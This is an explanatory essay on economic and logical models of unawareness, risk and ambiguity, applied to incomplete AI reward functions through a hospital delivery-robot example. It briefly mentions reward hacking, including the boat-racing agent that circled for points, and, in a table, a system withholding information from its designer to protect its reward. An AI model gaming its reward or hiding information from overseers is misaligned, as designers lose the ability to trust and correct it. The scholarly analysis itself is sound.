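# Formal models of unawareness and incomplete AI objectives

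## Three ways an objective can be incomplete

Unawareness, in economics and logic, means having no conception of a possibility. A doctor who has never heard of a disease has no opinion about whether her patient has it, and she does not know that she lacks one. This is different from thinking the disease unlikely. Schipper (2014), in the survey *Unawareness*, also distinguishes it from an ordinary lack of information, where a person knows the possibilities but not which one is true. Computer scientists published the first formal model of awareness in 1988. Economists later built their own models, partly to study how people trade and make contracts when some of them are unaware of certain possibilities.

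The models are relevant to AI because whoever sets an AI system's objective leaves things out. The designer may know what she has left out and how likely it is to matter, which economists call risk. She may know what she has left out but not have a firm estimate of how likely it is to matter, which they call ambiguity. Or she may never have thought of it, which they call unawareness. A robot can behave quite differently in each case.

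### Reward functions as contracts

An AI agent's objective is often a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes it as giving a value to every combination of a state of the world and an action. For each action, an agent that maximises reward multiplies the score in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

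*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two functions. The first, r\*, represents the designer's real preferences, which nobody can write down in full. The second, r̂, is the proxy that the agent maximises, and it only approximates r\*. Reward misspecification is the mismatch between them. The proxy can be learned from data. Developers of language models commonly record which of two answers people prefer, fit a neural network that predicts such choices, and use its scores as the reward. According to *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), such a reward still reflects human values only in the scenarios that designers or annotators supplied.

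In a standard example, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points for hitting targets. The system scored highly by going in circles to hit targets, and never finished the race. The designers had chosen a reward that suited the races they imagined, and had not considered that a boat could score highly without finishing.

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. When a principal hires an agent, the ideal is a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Writing one is routinely impossible. For example, an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete in the same way, and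 that misspecification is therefore routine and largely unavoidable.

The parallel between contracts and reward functions is imperfect because law and custom make many gaps in human contracts harmless, while a bare reward function has no such safeguards. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. Its reward counts only boxes, so it ignores the vase. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would still walk around the vase, because law, custom and her own embarrassment give her reasons to avoid breaking it.

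An objective can also have gaps for reasons other than a failure of imagination. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match economists' reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for misspecified rewards. They do not sort the reasons by who is aware of what, so the table below condenses their list and adds a last column that does this using Schipper's definition.

| Why a contract lacks a term | Counterpart in a reward function | Is anyone unaware? |
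|---|---|---|
| The parties did not think of a circumstance | The designer did not think of it | Yes |
| Finding and describing the circumstances costs too much | Engineering and design cost too much | Sometimes: the designer may skip a case she knows, or skip the search that would have found a new one |
| A court cannot observe or verify the circumstance, or nobody can describe it clearly | No known technique can implement the reward | No |
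| The parties plan to renegotiate, or to let a third party fill the gap | The designer plans to revise the reward, or to let a third party complete it | Not necessarily |
| One party omits a term for its own advantage | The designer withholds information from a learning system, or a system withholds it from the designer to protect its present reward | Possibly one side, by the other's choice |

Only the failure to think of a circumstance is strictly unawareness. Both parties to a contract may foresee a circumstance that no court can verify, although Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, found that formal models of unawareness and unverifiability look very similar. A school that declines to tie teachers' pay to test scores knows that creative problem-solving matters, but cannot measure it well and fears that teachers would neglect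 it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) puts the designer of an AI system in a similar position, with an evaluation that covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. This can happen even if the designer could name every missing dimension.

A harder case is an objective left incomplete because thinking takes effort. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, models parties who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". A buyer and a seller know one design for a good. They also know that another design might suit the buyer better, but neither can describe it until one of them puts in the effort to think and finds it. Tirole gives the example that anyone could foresee that the price of oil may rise, yet people sign contracts without having thought of it. A designer who decides against another week of review is in much the same position, because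 she saves the week without knowing what the review would have found.

Companies that train language models now write their guidance with awareness of unawareness, since they know it has gaps but cannot list them. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". They expect their own text to prove underspecified in places and intend to revise it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, with a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says the company wants models to exercise good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. A plan to revise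 does not always show awareness of unawareness, because a designer who plans to revise an objective once she hears whether the hospital will open a new wing knows exactly what she is waiting to learn.

### One robot under risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Imagine a robot that makes deliveries in a hospital. It can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 6. The short route crosses a laboratory corridor, and if the robot spoils an experiment on the way, the trip is worth −20 instead of 10. Write p for the probability that this happens. The expected value of the short route is then

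10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p,

which equals 6, the value of the long route, when p is about 0.13. Below that figure the short route is better on average, and above it the long one is.

Schipper defines risk as the case where the decision maker conceives of all the relevant contingencies and can assign them probabilities. Let p be 0.1, so that the short route spoils an experiment on about one trip in ten. That route is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the robot takes it. A designer who accepts these numbers has no reason to object, because the calculation already includes the damage.

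Under ambiguity the decision maker still conceives of every contingency but has trouble assigning probabilities to them. If the laboratory is new, its staff may know only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.30. The expected value of the short route is then between 1 and 8.5. This range includes the break-even point, so either route could be better. An agent that follows the maxmin rule picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value. That value is 1 for the short route and 6 for the long route, so the agent takes the long route.

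The caution comes from the rule, not from ambiguity itself. A robot that settled on 0.1 as its best guess would again arrive at 7 and take the corridor. The defining feature of this case is a set of probabilities that the decision maker cannot narrow to one. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who consults an AI that may wish to help or to harm. It also uses a set of distributions, which it calls the designer's ambiguity set.

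Under unawareness, the experiment is missing from the model. The robot's state space, the list of ways the world could be that its model distinguishes, has no entry in which a trip spoils anything. The robot values the short route through the corridor at 10 and the long one at 6, so it takes the short one. Its calculation doesn't include p at all, which is different from judging the danger to be small. It also favours the corridor by the widest margin, 4 points compared with 1 for the robot that knows the odds. If the true probability is 0.3, each trip through the corridor is really worth 1, so the robot gives up 5 points per trip.

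The unaware robot's sum is the same as if it treated p as zero, but Dekel and colleagues argue that being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability zero. Suppose somebody announces that a trip through the corridor might or might not spoil an experiment. This tells the robot nothing new if it has already considered the event and given it probability zero. If it had never considered the event, the announcement can change its decision, even though it is true whatever happens, because the robot now has to ask how likely the event is and how bad it would be. Whether an observer could detect the difference from choices alone is a separate and harder question, which behavioural tests address.

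Dekel and colleagues add that an unforeseen contingency may be something the person could have conceived of but did not think of at the time. This is looser than the everyday sense of "unaware", but it fits designers well, because many would recognise the omitted experiment once somebody mentioned it.

There is a serious argument that none of this matters much. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, show that the parties' inability to describe or foresee future states need not prevent an optimal contract, provided that they can forecast their own payoffs probabilistically. Dekel and colleagues make a similar point about a drive to work: if the driver has a good estimate of how long each route takes, it doesn't matter which causes of delay they have thought of. Similarly, a designer who scored the robot's corridor from the average result of past trips,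 including the harm from spoiled experiments, would have written down 7 without ever having heard of the laboratory.

The argument holds for a task that repeats under stable conditions with accurate records. It fails if the laboratory moved in last week, or if nobody connected the ruined samples with the deliveries. Dekel and colleagues call the assumption about payoffs inappropriate for unforeseen contingencies, though they doubt that dropping it would change the contract theory in interesting ways. The objection seems stronger for reward design, since a designer who could forecast the payoff of every action would have little need to worry about what her reward function omits.

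A robot could also know that its model is incomplete without knowing where. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, put people in roughly this state. Participants chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a lottery with seven outcomes, including a chocolate bar and a loss of 20 euros. One group saw all the outcomes and their probabilities, another saw all the outcomes without the probabilities, and a third at first saw only four outcomes, all of them gains. The instructions told the third group that the list was incomplete, a warning that the robot lacks. When everyone later faced new lotteries with nothing hidden, the people who had seen the partial list chose the high-variance ones least often, and those who had seen everything chose them most often. The experiment measured this later effect, not how people decide while outcomes are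 missing.

Such a warning does not turn unawareness into risk, because the agent still doesn't know which possibilities it is missing. If it did, it could shift a little probability onto them, as *Unintended Consequences* (2026) observes. Knowing only that something is missing, it can guess how likely each action is to bring a surprise and how good or bad surprises tend to be. The robot might therefore distrust corridors it has rarely used, but it would have no reason to ask about experiments.

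### The agent, the designer, or both

So far the robot and its designer have shared one view of the hospital, but their views can differ, and it matters which of them is unaware of a possibility. Here, a machine is "aware" of a possibility if its model distinguishes it; the word implies nothing about experience. The laboratory can affect the robot's choice only if the robot's model includes a state in which the experiment is spoiled and the reward function penalizes that state. In the simplest version of each case, an unaware robot's model lacks the state, while an unaware designer's reward function lacks the penalty.

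| Who is unaware | State "experiment spoiled" in the robot's model | Penalty in the reward function | Who could supply what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | Absent | Present | The designer |
| Designer only | Present | Absent | The robot, if it reports what it predicts |
| Both | Absent | Absent | Laboratory staff, or an accident |

When only the agent is unaware, the designer has written the −20 into the reward, but the robot's model never generates a state where it applies, so the short route scores 10. The designer can fix this by telling the robot about the laboratory. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) demonstrates this kind of fix in a standard model of step-by-step decisions. An expert's advice introduces factors that the learner's model lacked, and the learner reaches optimal behaviour in problems with around a million states. *MDPs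 with Unawareness* (2014) concentrates on missing actions and holds that missing states cause no major problems. That is reasonable for a learner in a game, where finding a missing state by accident does little harm, but the robot would find its missing state by ruining somebody's work.

When only the designer is unaware, giving the robot a more accurate model doesn't help. Suppose the hospital robot's records show, correctly, that one corridor trip in ten makes the laboratory start its work again. The reward function gives 10 for a delivery either way, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. The robot predicts the damage and still takes the short route, and it gets no reward for telling the designer what it knows. The boat race is another example, because training found a strategy the designers had not imagined. Some of this unawareness comes with using capable agents at all.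 Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, and a designer who does not know the method will not know all its side effects either.

When the designer and the robot are both unaware, they can question each other at length and still conclude that the short route is worth 10. Tirole's buyer and seller also start out unaware, each knowing only the standard design, and one of them has to discover the alternative by thinking. The robot would have to learn what it had missed from the laboratory staff or from the first ruined experiment.

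Each party can also be unaware of something the other knows. In an example that Schipper uses to compare formal models, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and a buyer knows of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has any conception of the event the other knows about, but each knows that the other is missing something. The same would be true of a designer who knows about the experiments and a robot whose records show that the long route floods in winter. No single list of states can represent both parties' views, so a model of their situation has to specify which list belongs to which party.

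## State spaces that leave room for unawareness

In a state space, an event is a set of states. Suppose the hospital robot's states record two facts, whether something blocks the laboratory corridor and whether an experiment is running. These give four states, and the event "an experiment is running" contains two of them. Economists describe an agent's information by specifying, for each state, the set of states the agent considers possible when that state is the true one. The agent knows an event if every state it considers possible is in the event. For a robot, knowing an event means only that its model has ruled out every state outside it.

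An ordinary lack of knowledge is easy to represent this way. If the robot considers all four states possible whichever one is true, it doesn't know whether an experiment is running, and it knows that it doesn't know. Logicians call this knowledge of one's own ignorance negative introspection. Somebody who has never thought of experiments doesn't seem to have it, so some economists tried to model unawareness by letting negative introspection fail.

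*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the problem with a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. If a man breaks in (state a), the dog barks. If a dog breaks in (state b), the cat howls. If nobody comes (state c), the night is silent. Watson understands both noises but draws no conclusion from silence, so in state c he considers all three states possible. He then doesn't know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he considers state a possible, and in state a he would know. This looks like unawareness of a human intruder.

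The problem arises with Watson's awareness of his own unawareness. He is unaware of the human intruder only in state c, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "nobody came". In every state, he doesn't know that nobody came, so he always knows that he doesn't know it. By the same test, he is aware of that event. So in state c, Watson has never thought of a human intruder, yet in the model he is aware that he hasn't.

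### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues show that the problem is general. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows event E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. The sign ¬ means "not", Ω is the whole state space, and ∅ is the empty set. X ⊆ Y means every state in X is also in Y. The theorem uses three axioms about unawareness and either of two assumptions about knowledge.

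| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | An agent unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E |
| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | The agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | The agent always knows whatever is true in every state |
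| Monotonicity | If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F) | An agent that knows E also knows whatever E implies |

Plausibility fits "unaware" only in the sense of failing to foresee something. Once a doctor is asked about a disease she has never heard of, she knows that she doesn't know what it is.

With necessitation, the proof takes four lines:

1. U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
2. UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E) instead of E.
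3. ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω), because KU introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, so that its complement is the whole space.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

So U(E) is empty for every event E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

The same steps apply to the robot. Suppose it is unaware of the experiment. Then it is unaware of being unaware, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the experiment. But the robot never knows about its own unawareness, so "the robot doesn't know that it is unaware of the experiment" is true in all four states. By necessitation the robot must then know this statement, which is a contradiction.

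Monotonicity causes a problem nearly as serious even if we drop necessitation, which seems to ask too much of an unaware agent by requiring it to know every truth about the state space. The first three lines still give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), so an agent that is unaware of E doesn't know Ω. Every event F implies Ω, so by monotonicity an agent that knew any F would also know Ω. An agent that is unaware of one thing therefore knows nothing. A robot with no concept of the experiment could not even know that a trolley was blocking the corridor in front of it.

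If both assumptions are dropped, the three axioms no longer imply this result. Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example in which the agent is unaware of two events and still knows something. They reject it because in one state the agent is aware of an event but doesn't know an obvious truth about it, such as that the event implies itself. The example violates a requirement they call weak necessitation, which says that an agent aware of at least one event knows Ω. Under this requirement, an agent that doesn't know Ω is unaware of every event. Together with the first three lines of the proof, this implies that an agent unaware of one event is unaware of all events and knows nothing.

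Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two features of ordinary state spaces. The first, which they call "real states", is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second, "event sufficiency", is that the agent cannot treat two statements differently if they are true in exactly the same states. The same states describe the world both as the analyst sees it and as the agent sees it. But if the robot has never conceived of the experiment, its own descriptions of the world should leave the experiment out.

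### Awareness sets

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoided event sufficiency in 1988, ten years before the theorem. Their awareness structures keep a single state space but attach to each state a list of the statements that the agent is aware of there. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) sets out these structures in detail. The agent implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also on the list. In the version that most later work uses, an agent is aware of a compound statement exactly when it is aware of every basic statement in it.

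Suppose the robot's list contains only statements about the corridor. "The corridor is blocked or it isn't" and "an experiment is running or it isn't" are both true in all four states, so an ordinary state space represents them as the same event. In an awareness structure, the robot explicitly knows the statement about the corridor but not the one about the experiment. The impossibility proof also fails at its last line. "The robot doesn't know that it is unaware of the experiment" is still true in every state, but the robot cannot explicitly know it because it mentions the experiment.

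The approach is flexible because the lists can be almost anything. Schipper suggests using them to model people who read search results from the top and stop at the first satisfactory one, so that their awareness depends on the order of the results. But implicit knowledge is an odd notion when the agent lacks the concept. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Agents in these structures even implicitly know exactly what they are unaware of.

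*Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) presents the disagreement as a dinner conversation. A computer scientist defends implicit knowledge as a tool for the designer of a system of connected computers, who may have a good idea of what information the system holds. Implicit knowledge also lets an analyst vary awareness while holding knowledge fixed. An economist replies that becoming aware of something would change an agent's state of mind, and the agent might then not know what it had implicitly known before. Implicit knowledge is also hard to test for, because asking an agent about something makes the agent aware of it. A designer who inspects a robot's records is closer to the situation the computer scientist describes. She can work out from the records that corridor trips disturb the laboratory, even if nothing in the robot's model represents an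 experiment.

Kubono and Tojo (2025) argue in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* that the standard definition of explicit knowledge, implicit knowledge plus awareness, is too weak. They imagine a geometry exam that asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. A student has learned all the necessary facts, but the rule about exterior angles doesn't come to mind, so she cannot complete the proof. Her implicit knowledge includes everything that follows from what she has learned, including the answer, and the question makes her aware of that answer as a possibility. By the standard definition, she explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, although she cannot work it out.

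In their alternative, an agent cannot distinguish two states that differ only in facts it is unaware of. The agent explicitly knows a statement only if the statement is true in every state it can reach by combining this unawareness with ordinary uncertainty. The student therefore doesn't explicitly know the angle, because she cannot tell the true state from one where the missing step is false, and in that state she could not rule out a different angle. A robot could be in the same position if asked whether the corridor would be closed tonight, when it could infer the answer only by reasoning about the experiment. The objection matters for any designer who assumes that a system can use whatever its data imply.

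### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, keep event sufficiency and give up real states. They replace the single state space with a lattice, an ordered collection of spaces in which some can describe more than others. Two facts about the hospital, b ("the corridor is blocked") and e ("an experiment is running"), give four spaces and nine states in total.

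| Space | States | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Full | (b, e), (b, ¬e), (¬b, e), (¬b, ¬e) | Corridor and experiment |
| Corridor | (b), (¬b) | Corridor only |
| Experiment | (e), (¬e) | Experiment only |
| Empty | A single blank state | Neither |

The full space is the richest, the empty space is the poorest, and neither the corridor space nor the experiment space is richer than the other. Projections connect the spaces by erasing facts. For example, the state (b, e) projects to (b) in the corridor space, to (e) in the experiment space and to the blank state in the empty space.

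An event consists of a set of states in one space, its base space, plus every state in a richer space that projects into that set. "An experiment is running" starts from (e) and adds (b, e) and (¬b, e). Its negation consists of the other states in the base space plus the richer states that project into them, which here are (¬e), (b, ¬e) and (¬b, ¬e). The remaining three of the nine states, (b), (¬b) and the blank state, belong to neither event because their spaces leave out whether an experiment is running.

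At every state, each agent has a possibility set whose members must all lie in one space no richer than the state's own. As usual, the agent knows an event E at states where its possibility set lies inside E. It is aware of E at states where its possibility set lies in a space that can describe E. Unawareness is the negation of awareness, with negation as defined on the lattice.

Suppose a trolley is blocking the corridor while an experiment is running, so the true state is (b, e). The robot sees the trolley through its camera but has no variable for experiments in its model, so its possibility set contains only (b), from the corridor space. The designer has the laboratory's timetable but cannot see the corridor, so she considers both (b, e) and (¬b, e) possible.

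| | Is the corridor blocked? | Is an experiment running? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Knows that it is | Unaware of the question |
| Designer | Doesn't know, and knows that she doesn't | Knows that one is |

The designer's ignorance of the trolley and the robot's unawareness of the experiment are now formally different. The designer can consider both possibilities for the corridor, and she could send somebody to look. The states in the robot's possibility set don't specify whether an experiment is running. Heifetz and colleagues prove that an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of its negation, so the robot, which is unaware that an experiment might be running, is also unaware that one might not be.

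The lattice also represents what each party thinks about the other. In both states the designer considers possible, the robot's possibility set lies in the corridor space, so she knows that the robot is unaware of the experiment. The robot considers only (b) possible, and at (b) the designer's possibility set is (b) and (¬b), her earlier states with the experiment erased. The robot therefore concludes correctly that she doesn't know about the trolley, but it cannot represent her knowing anything about experiments. If the designer had never thought of the experiment either, her possibility set at the true state would also be (b) and (¬b), and each would think the other had a complete picture.

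The impossibility proof now fails at its third line. The robot still never knows that it is unaware of the experiment, so K(U(E)) is still empty. But the negation of that empty event now contains only the six states that can describe the experiment, rather than all nine. Call this set T. The third line now yields ¬K(T), which does not contradict necessitation, because necessitation concerns the set of all nine states. The robot does not know T, since the state it considers possible, (b), lies outside T. Heifetz and colleagues prove that being aware of E is the same as knowing T, so ¬K(T) is equivalent to U(E), and the proof only returns to its starting assumption that the robot is unaware of the experiment.

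The restriction on what counts as an event is essential. If an analyst put all nine states in one space and took ordinary complements, the 1998 theorem would apply again. The robot would also seem deluded, because at (b, e) it would rule out the true state in favour of a different one. In the lattice the robot is not mistaken, since (b) is a correct but incomplete description of (b, e).

According to Schipper, Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved that the lattice and the usual kind of awareness structure can express the same facts about knowledge and awareness. Belardinelli and Schipper extend the equivalence to implicit knowledge. The choice between them is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. An awareness structure describes the situation from outside, and showing it to the robot would make the robot aware of the experiment. The lattice contains each party's own model. The robot's model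 consists of the corridor space and the empty space, while the designer's is the entire lattice.

Having separate models can change what the parties agree to. In a version of the owner and buyer example that Heifetz and colleagues work out, the firm is worth 100, the lawsuit would lower its value by 10, and the innovation would raise it by 10. The owner knows only of the possible lawsuit, so he values the firm at 90 or 100. The buyer knows only of the possible innovation, so she values it at 100 or 110. She offers 100 and he accepts. Each expects to gain and believes that the other sees a firm worth exactly 100. Their willingness to trade is common knowledge: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. This combination is impossible in an ordinary state space where agents know only truths and know what they know. Agreement between a designer and a robot would likewise be poor evidence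 that they have considered the same possibilities.

### Knowing that something is missing

KU introspection rules out knowing that one is unaware of a particular event, but it leaves open whether one can know that there is *something* one is unaware of. Schipper repeats Halpern and Rêgo's example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist probably knows of diseases that the doctor has never heard of. The referral is sensible even though the doctor cannot name any of these diseases.

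Halpern and Rêgo model this by adding quantifiers, the logician's "for all" and "there exists", to awareness structures. The agent can then consider the statement "there exists a statement of which I am unaware" without naming one. In their first version, an agent could not be uncertain about whether it was aware of everything, though most people would admit to this uncertainty. They later removed this limitation by letting different states have different vocabularies. Suppose the robot considers two states possible. In the first, the only facts are about the corridor. The second has a further fact, which the analyst labels q and of which the robot is unaware. The robot is aware of everything in the first state but not in the second, and it cannot tell which is the true one.

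The quantifiers cover only statements that contain no quantifiers, which avoids a paradox. Without this restriction, an agent that knew it was unaware of everything would have to be aware of at least that fact.

*Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper 2022), a preliminary paper, does something similar with the lattice. Each state gets a domain of discourse, a set of events that people can refer to there, including events that cannot be described in the state's own space. In Schipper's example, a German hears an Inuit speaker mention "muruaneq", a kind of soft deep snow. He doesn't understand the word and cannot imagine situations in which the remark would be true, but he can tell that the word refers to something. Similarly, the robot could recognize that a notice on the laboratory door contains a term outside its model. It could then know that there might be an event it is unaware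 of, while all three of the 1998 axioms still hold for every particular event.

Suspecting that something is missing can be enough to change behaviour. Schipper reports a result by Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung that speculative trades like the one between the owner and the buyer do not occur among agents who always consider it possible that they are unaware of something.

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a single state space. Rathke drops necessitation, keeps monotonicity and assumes that agents know only truths. The event that the agent doesn't know everything is ¬K(Ω). If the agent knew this event, the event would be true, so the agent would not know Ω. But the event implies Ω, so by monotonicity the agent would also know Ω, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore never knows that its knowledge is incomplete.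 After learning something new, it can tell that its knowledge was incomplete before, but it can't tell whether anything is still missing.

The proof is correct, but it covers an agent that doesn't know Ω and therefore, by monotonicity, knows no event at all. This is the trivial case that Dekel and colleagues warned about. The proof has little bearing on a robot that knows a good deal about corridors and nothing about experiments.

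### Defences of a single state space

Some authors think economists gave up on ordinary state spaces too quickly. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that unaware agents violate necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows genuine unawareness. Such a repair needs more than a new form of necessitation, however, because an unaware agent knows nothing as long as the three axioms and monotonicity hold.

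Fritz and Lederman make a stronger case in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2015). The 1998 proof assumes that the three axioms hold in every state. Fritz and Lederman argue that the axioms need to hold only in states that represent situations the analyst wants to describe. A model often contains other states whose only purpose is to represent what an agent fails to know. For example, a model of rational players who doubt each other's rationality must include states where the players are irrational, although nobody intends these states as predictions.

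Such extra states seem unavoidable here. By AU introspection and plausibility, an unaware robot doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware. The usual way to represent not knowing something is to include a state in which it is false. Here, that is a state in which the robot knows that it is unaware, so KU introspection fails there. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model that includes such a state. In the one state meant to describe reality, the agent is unaware of an event and all three axioms hold. Necessitation and monotonicity hold in every state. The third line of the impossibility proof fails in this model because it requires KU introspection in every state.

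Their approach also makes awareness of unawareness easy to add. In a four-state example, the agent knows that it is unaware of something, but there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of.

Fritz and Lederman then find a different problem with single state spaces, which arises even if the axioms apply only to the intended states. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. Now take an agent aware of some event E. In an ordinary state space, E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", so the agent is aware of Ω. It is also aware of ∅, because Ω is the negation of ∅. But ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

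Fritz and Lederman avoid this by rejecting the rule about "and", at least for some meanings of "aware". They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. In an ordinary state space, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" is the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", since neither can be true. Someone without the concept of a black hole can still conceive of the contradiction about sheep. They conclude that conceiving of a combined event does not require conceiving of each part, and they argue the same for attention. They also doubt that plausibility holds for attention, because people know that the universe contains more than four stars even when they are not thinking about the number of stars.

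This defence works better for some cases of incomplete objectives than for others. A single state space may adequately describe a designer who knows what an experiment is but didn't think of it while writing the reward function. The robot in the example is different because its model is an explicit list of variables. If it can represent "the corridor is blocked and an experiment is running", it must have a variable for each part, so the rule about "and" holds for it. The lattice or an awareness set therefore seems to describe the robot better, though it is much less clear whether a neural network has any such list.

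## Telling risk, ambiguity and unawareness apart by choices

An observer who can't inspect an agent's variables has to rely on its behaviour. The observer learns little from the hospital robot's choice of route, because the robot takes the short route both when it knows the odds of spoiling an experiment and when it has no concept of experiments.

The observer can learn more from bets. Let E be the event that the next trip through the corridor would spoil an experiment. One ticket gives the robot 10 points of reward if E is true, another gives it 10 points if E is false, and each gives nothing otherwise. The most the robot would give up for each ticket shows how it treats E.

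### A test for each case

Under risk, a single probability explains every price. A robot that gives E probability 0.1 pays up to 1 point for the ticket on E and up to 9 for the ticket against it. The two prices add up to 10, which is what the tickets together are certain to pay. The same 0.1 must also explain the robot's other choices, such as taking a short route worth 7 over a long one worth 6. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea of inferring probabilities from bets. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) recount in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that Leonard Savage combined this idea with expected utility in 1954, and that the result became the standard theory.

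In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people bet in ways that no single probability can explain. Svetlova and van Elst illustrate this with two coins, one thoroughly tested and found fair, and one that nobody knows anything about. Suppose a person would rather bet on the tested coin when the prize is for heads, and also when it is for tails. Let q be her probability that the untested coin lands heads. The first preference implies that q is below ½. The second implies that 1 − q is below ½, which means q is above ½, so no value of q fits both preferences.

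The robot shows the same pattern if it follows the maxmin rule and knows only that the probability of E lies between 0.05 and 0.30. It values the ticket on E at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the ticket against E at 0.70 × 10 = 7. Similar tickets on and against a random draw known to come up one time in ten are worth 1 and 9, so the robot prefers the draw to E whether it is betting for or against. Its prices for the two tickets on E add up to 7.5, which is 2.5 less than the 10 they are sure to pay together. This difference is 10 times the width of the robot's range of probabilities.

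A robot with the same range that acted on a best guess of 0.1 would still pay 1 and 9 for the tickets, just like a robot under risk. We can also read probabilities from prices only because the robot cares solely about expected points. A person who dislikes risk might pay less than the expected value for both tickets even without ambiguity, so Ellsberg's test compares bets with the same prize.

The test for unawareness uses null events. An event is null if changing what happens in it, with everything else held fixed, never changes a choice. In symbols, write f<sub>E</sub>g for the option that pays according to f where E is true and according to g everywhere else. E is null if the agent is indifferent between f<sub>E</sub>g and h<sub>E</sub>g for all f, g and h. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses this to define three attitudes:

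- The agent knows E if "not E" is null and E is not.
- The agent is aware of E if at least one of E and "not E" is not null.
- The agent is unaware of E if both are null.

Under some conditions on preferences, Schipper proves that these definitions agree exactly with knowledge, awareness and unawareness in the lattice of state spaces. In that lattice, an option has a payoff in every state of every space, including states that cannot describe the option's conditions. Suppose the tickets pay nothing in the states that leave out experiments. An unaware robot considers only those states, so it treats both tickets as worthless.

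| How the robot treats E | Price of the ticket on E | Price of the ticket against E | Price of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: probability 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ambiguity: 0.05 to 0.30, maxmin rule | 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Probability zero | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Unawareness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most for identifying unawareness. The unaware robot would pay nothing for a pair of tickets that is certain to yield 10 points, while any agent that understood the tickets would pay something for them.

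### Why probability zero is different

The table shows that being unaware of an event does not, in general, lead to the same choices as giving it probability zero. If E has probability zero, its negation has probability one, so the robot pays the full 10 points for the ticket against E. An unaware robot has no such certainty and pays nothing for that ticket. The two are nonetheless sometimes equated, and Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* quotes a referee who called it folk wisdom that unawareness "is often nothing but another name for 0-probability belief".

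In Schipper's example, a person is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit under contract 1, and the seller bears it under contract 2. Contract 3 is the same as contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but she turns down contract 3 because she is certain she would have to pay extra. A buyer who is indifferent among all three must be unaware of the lawsuit, since she cannot give probability zero to both the lawsuit and its absence.

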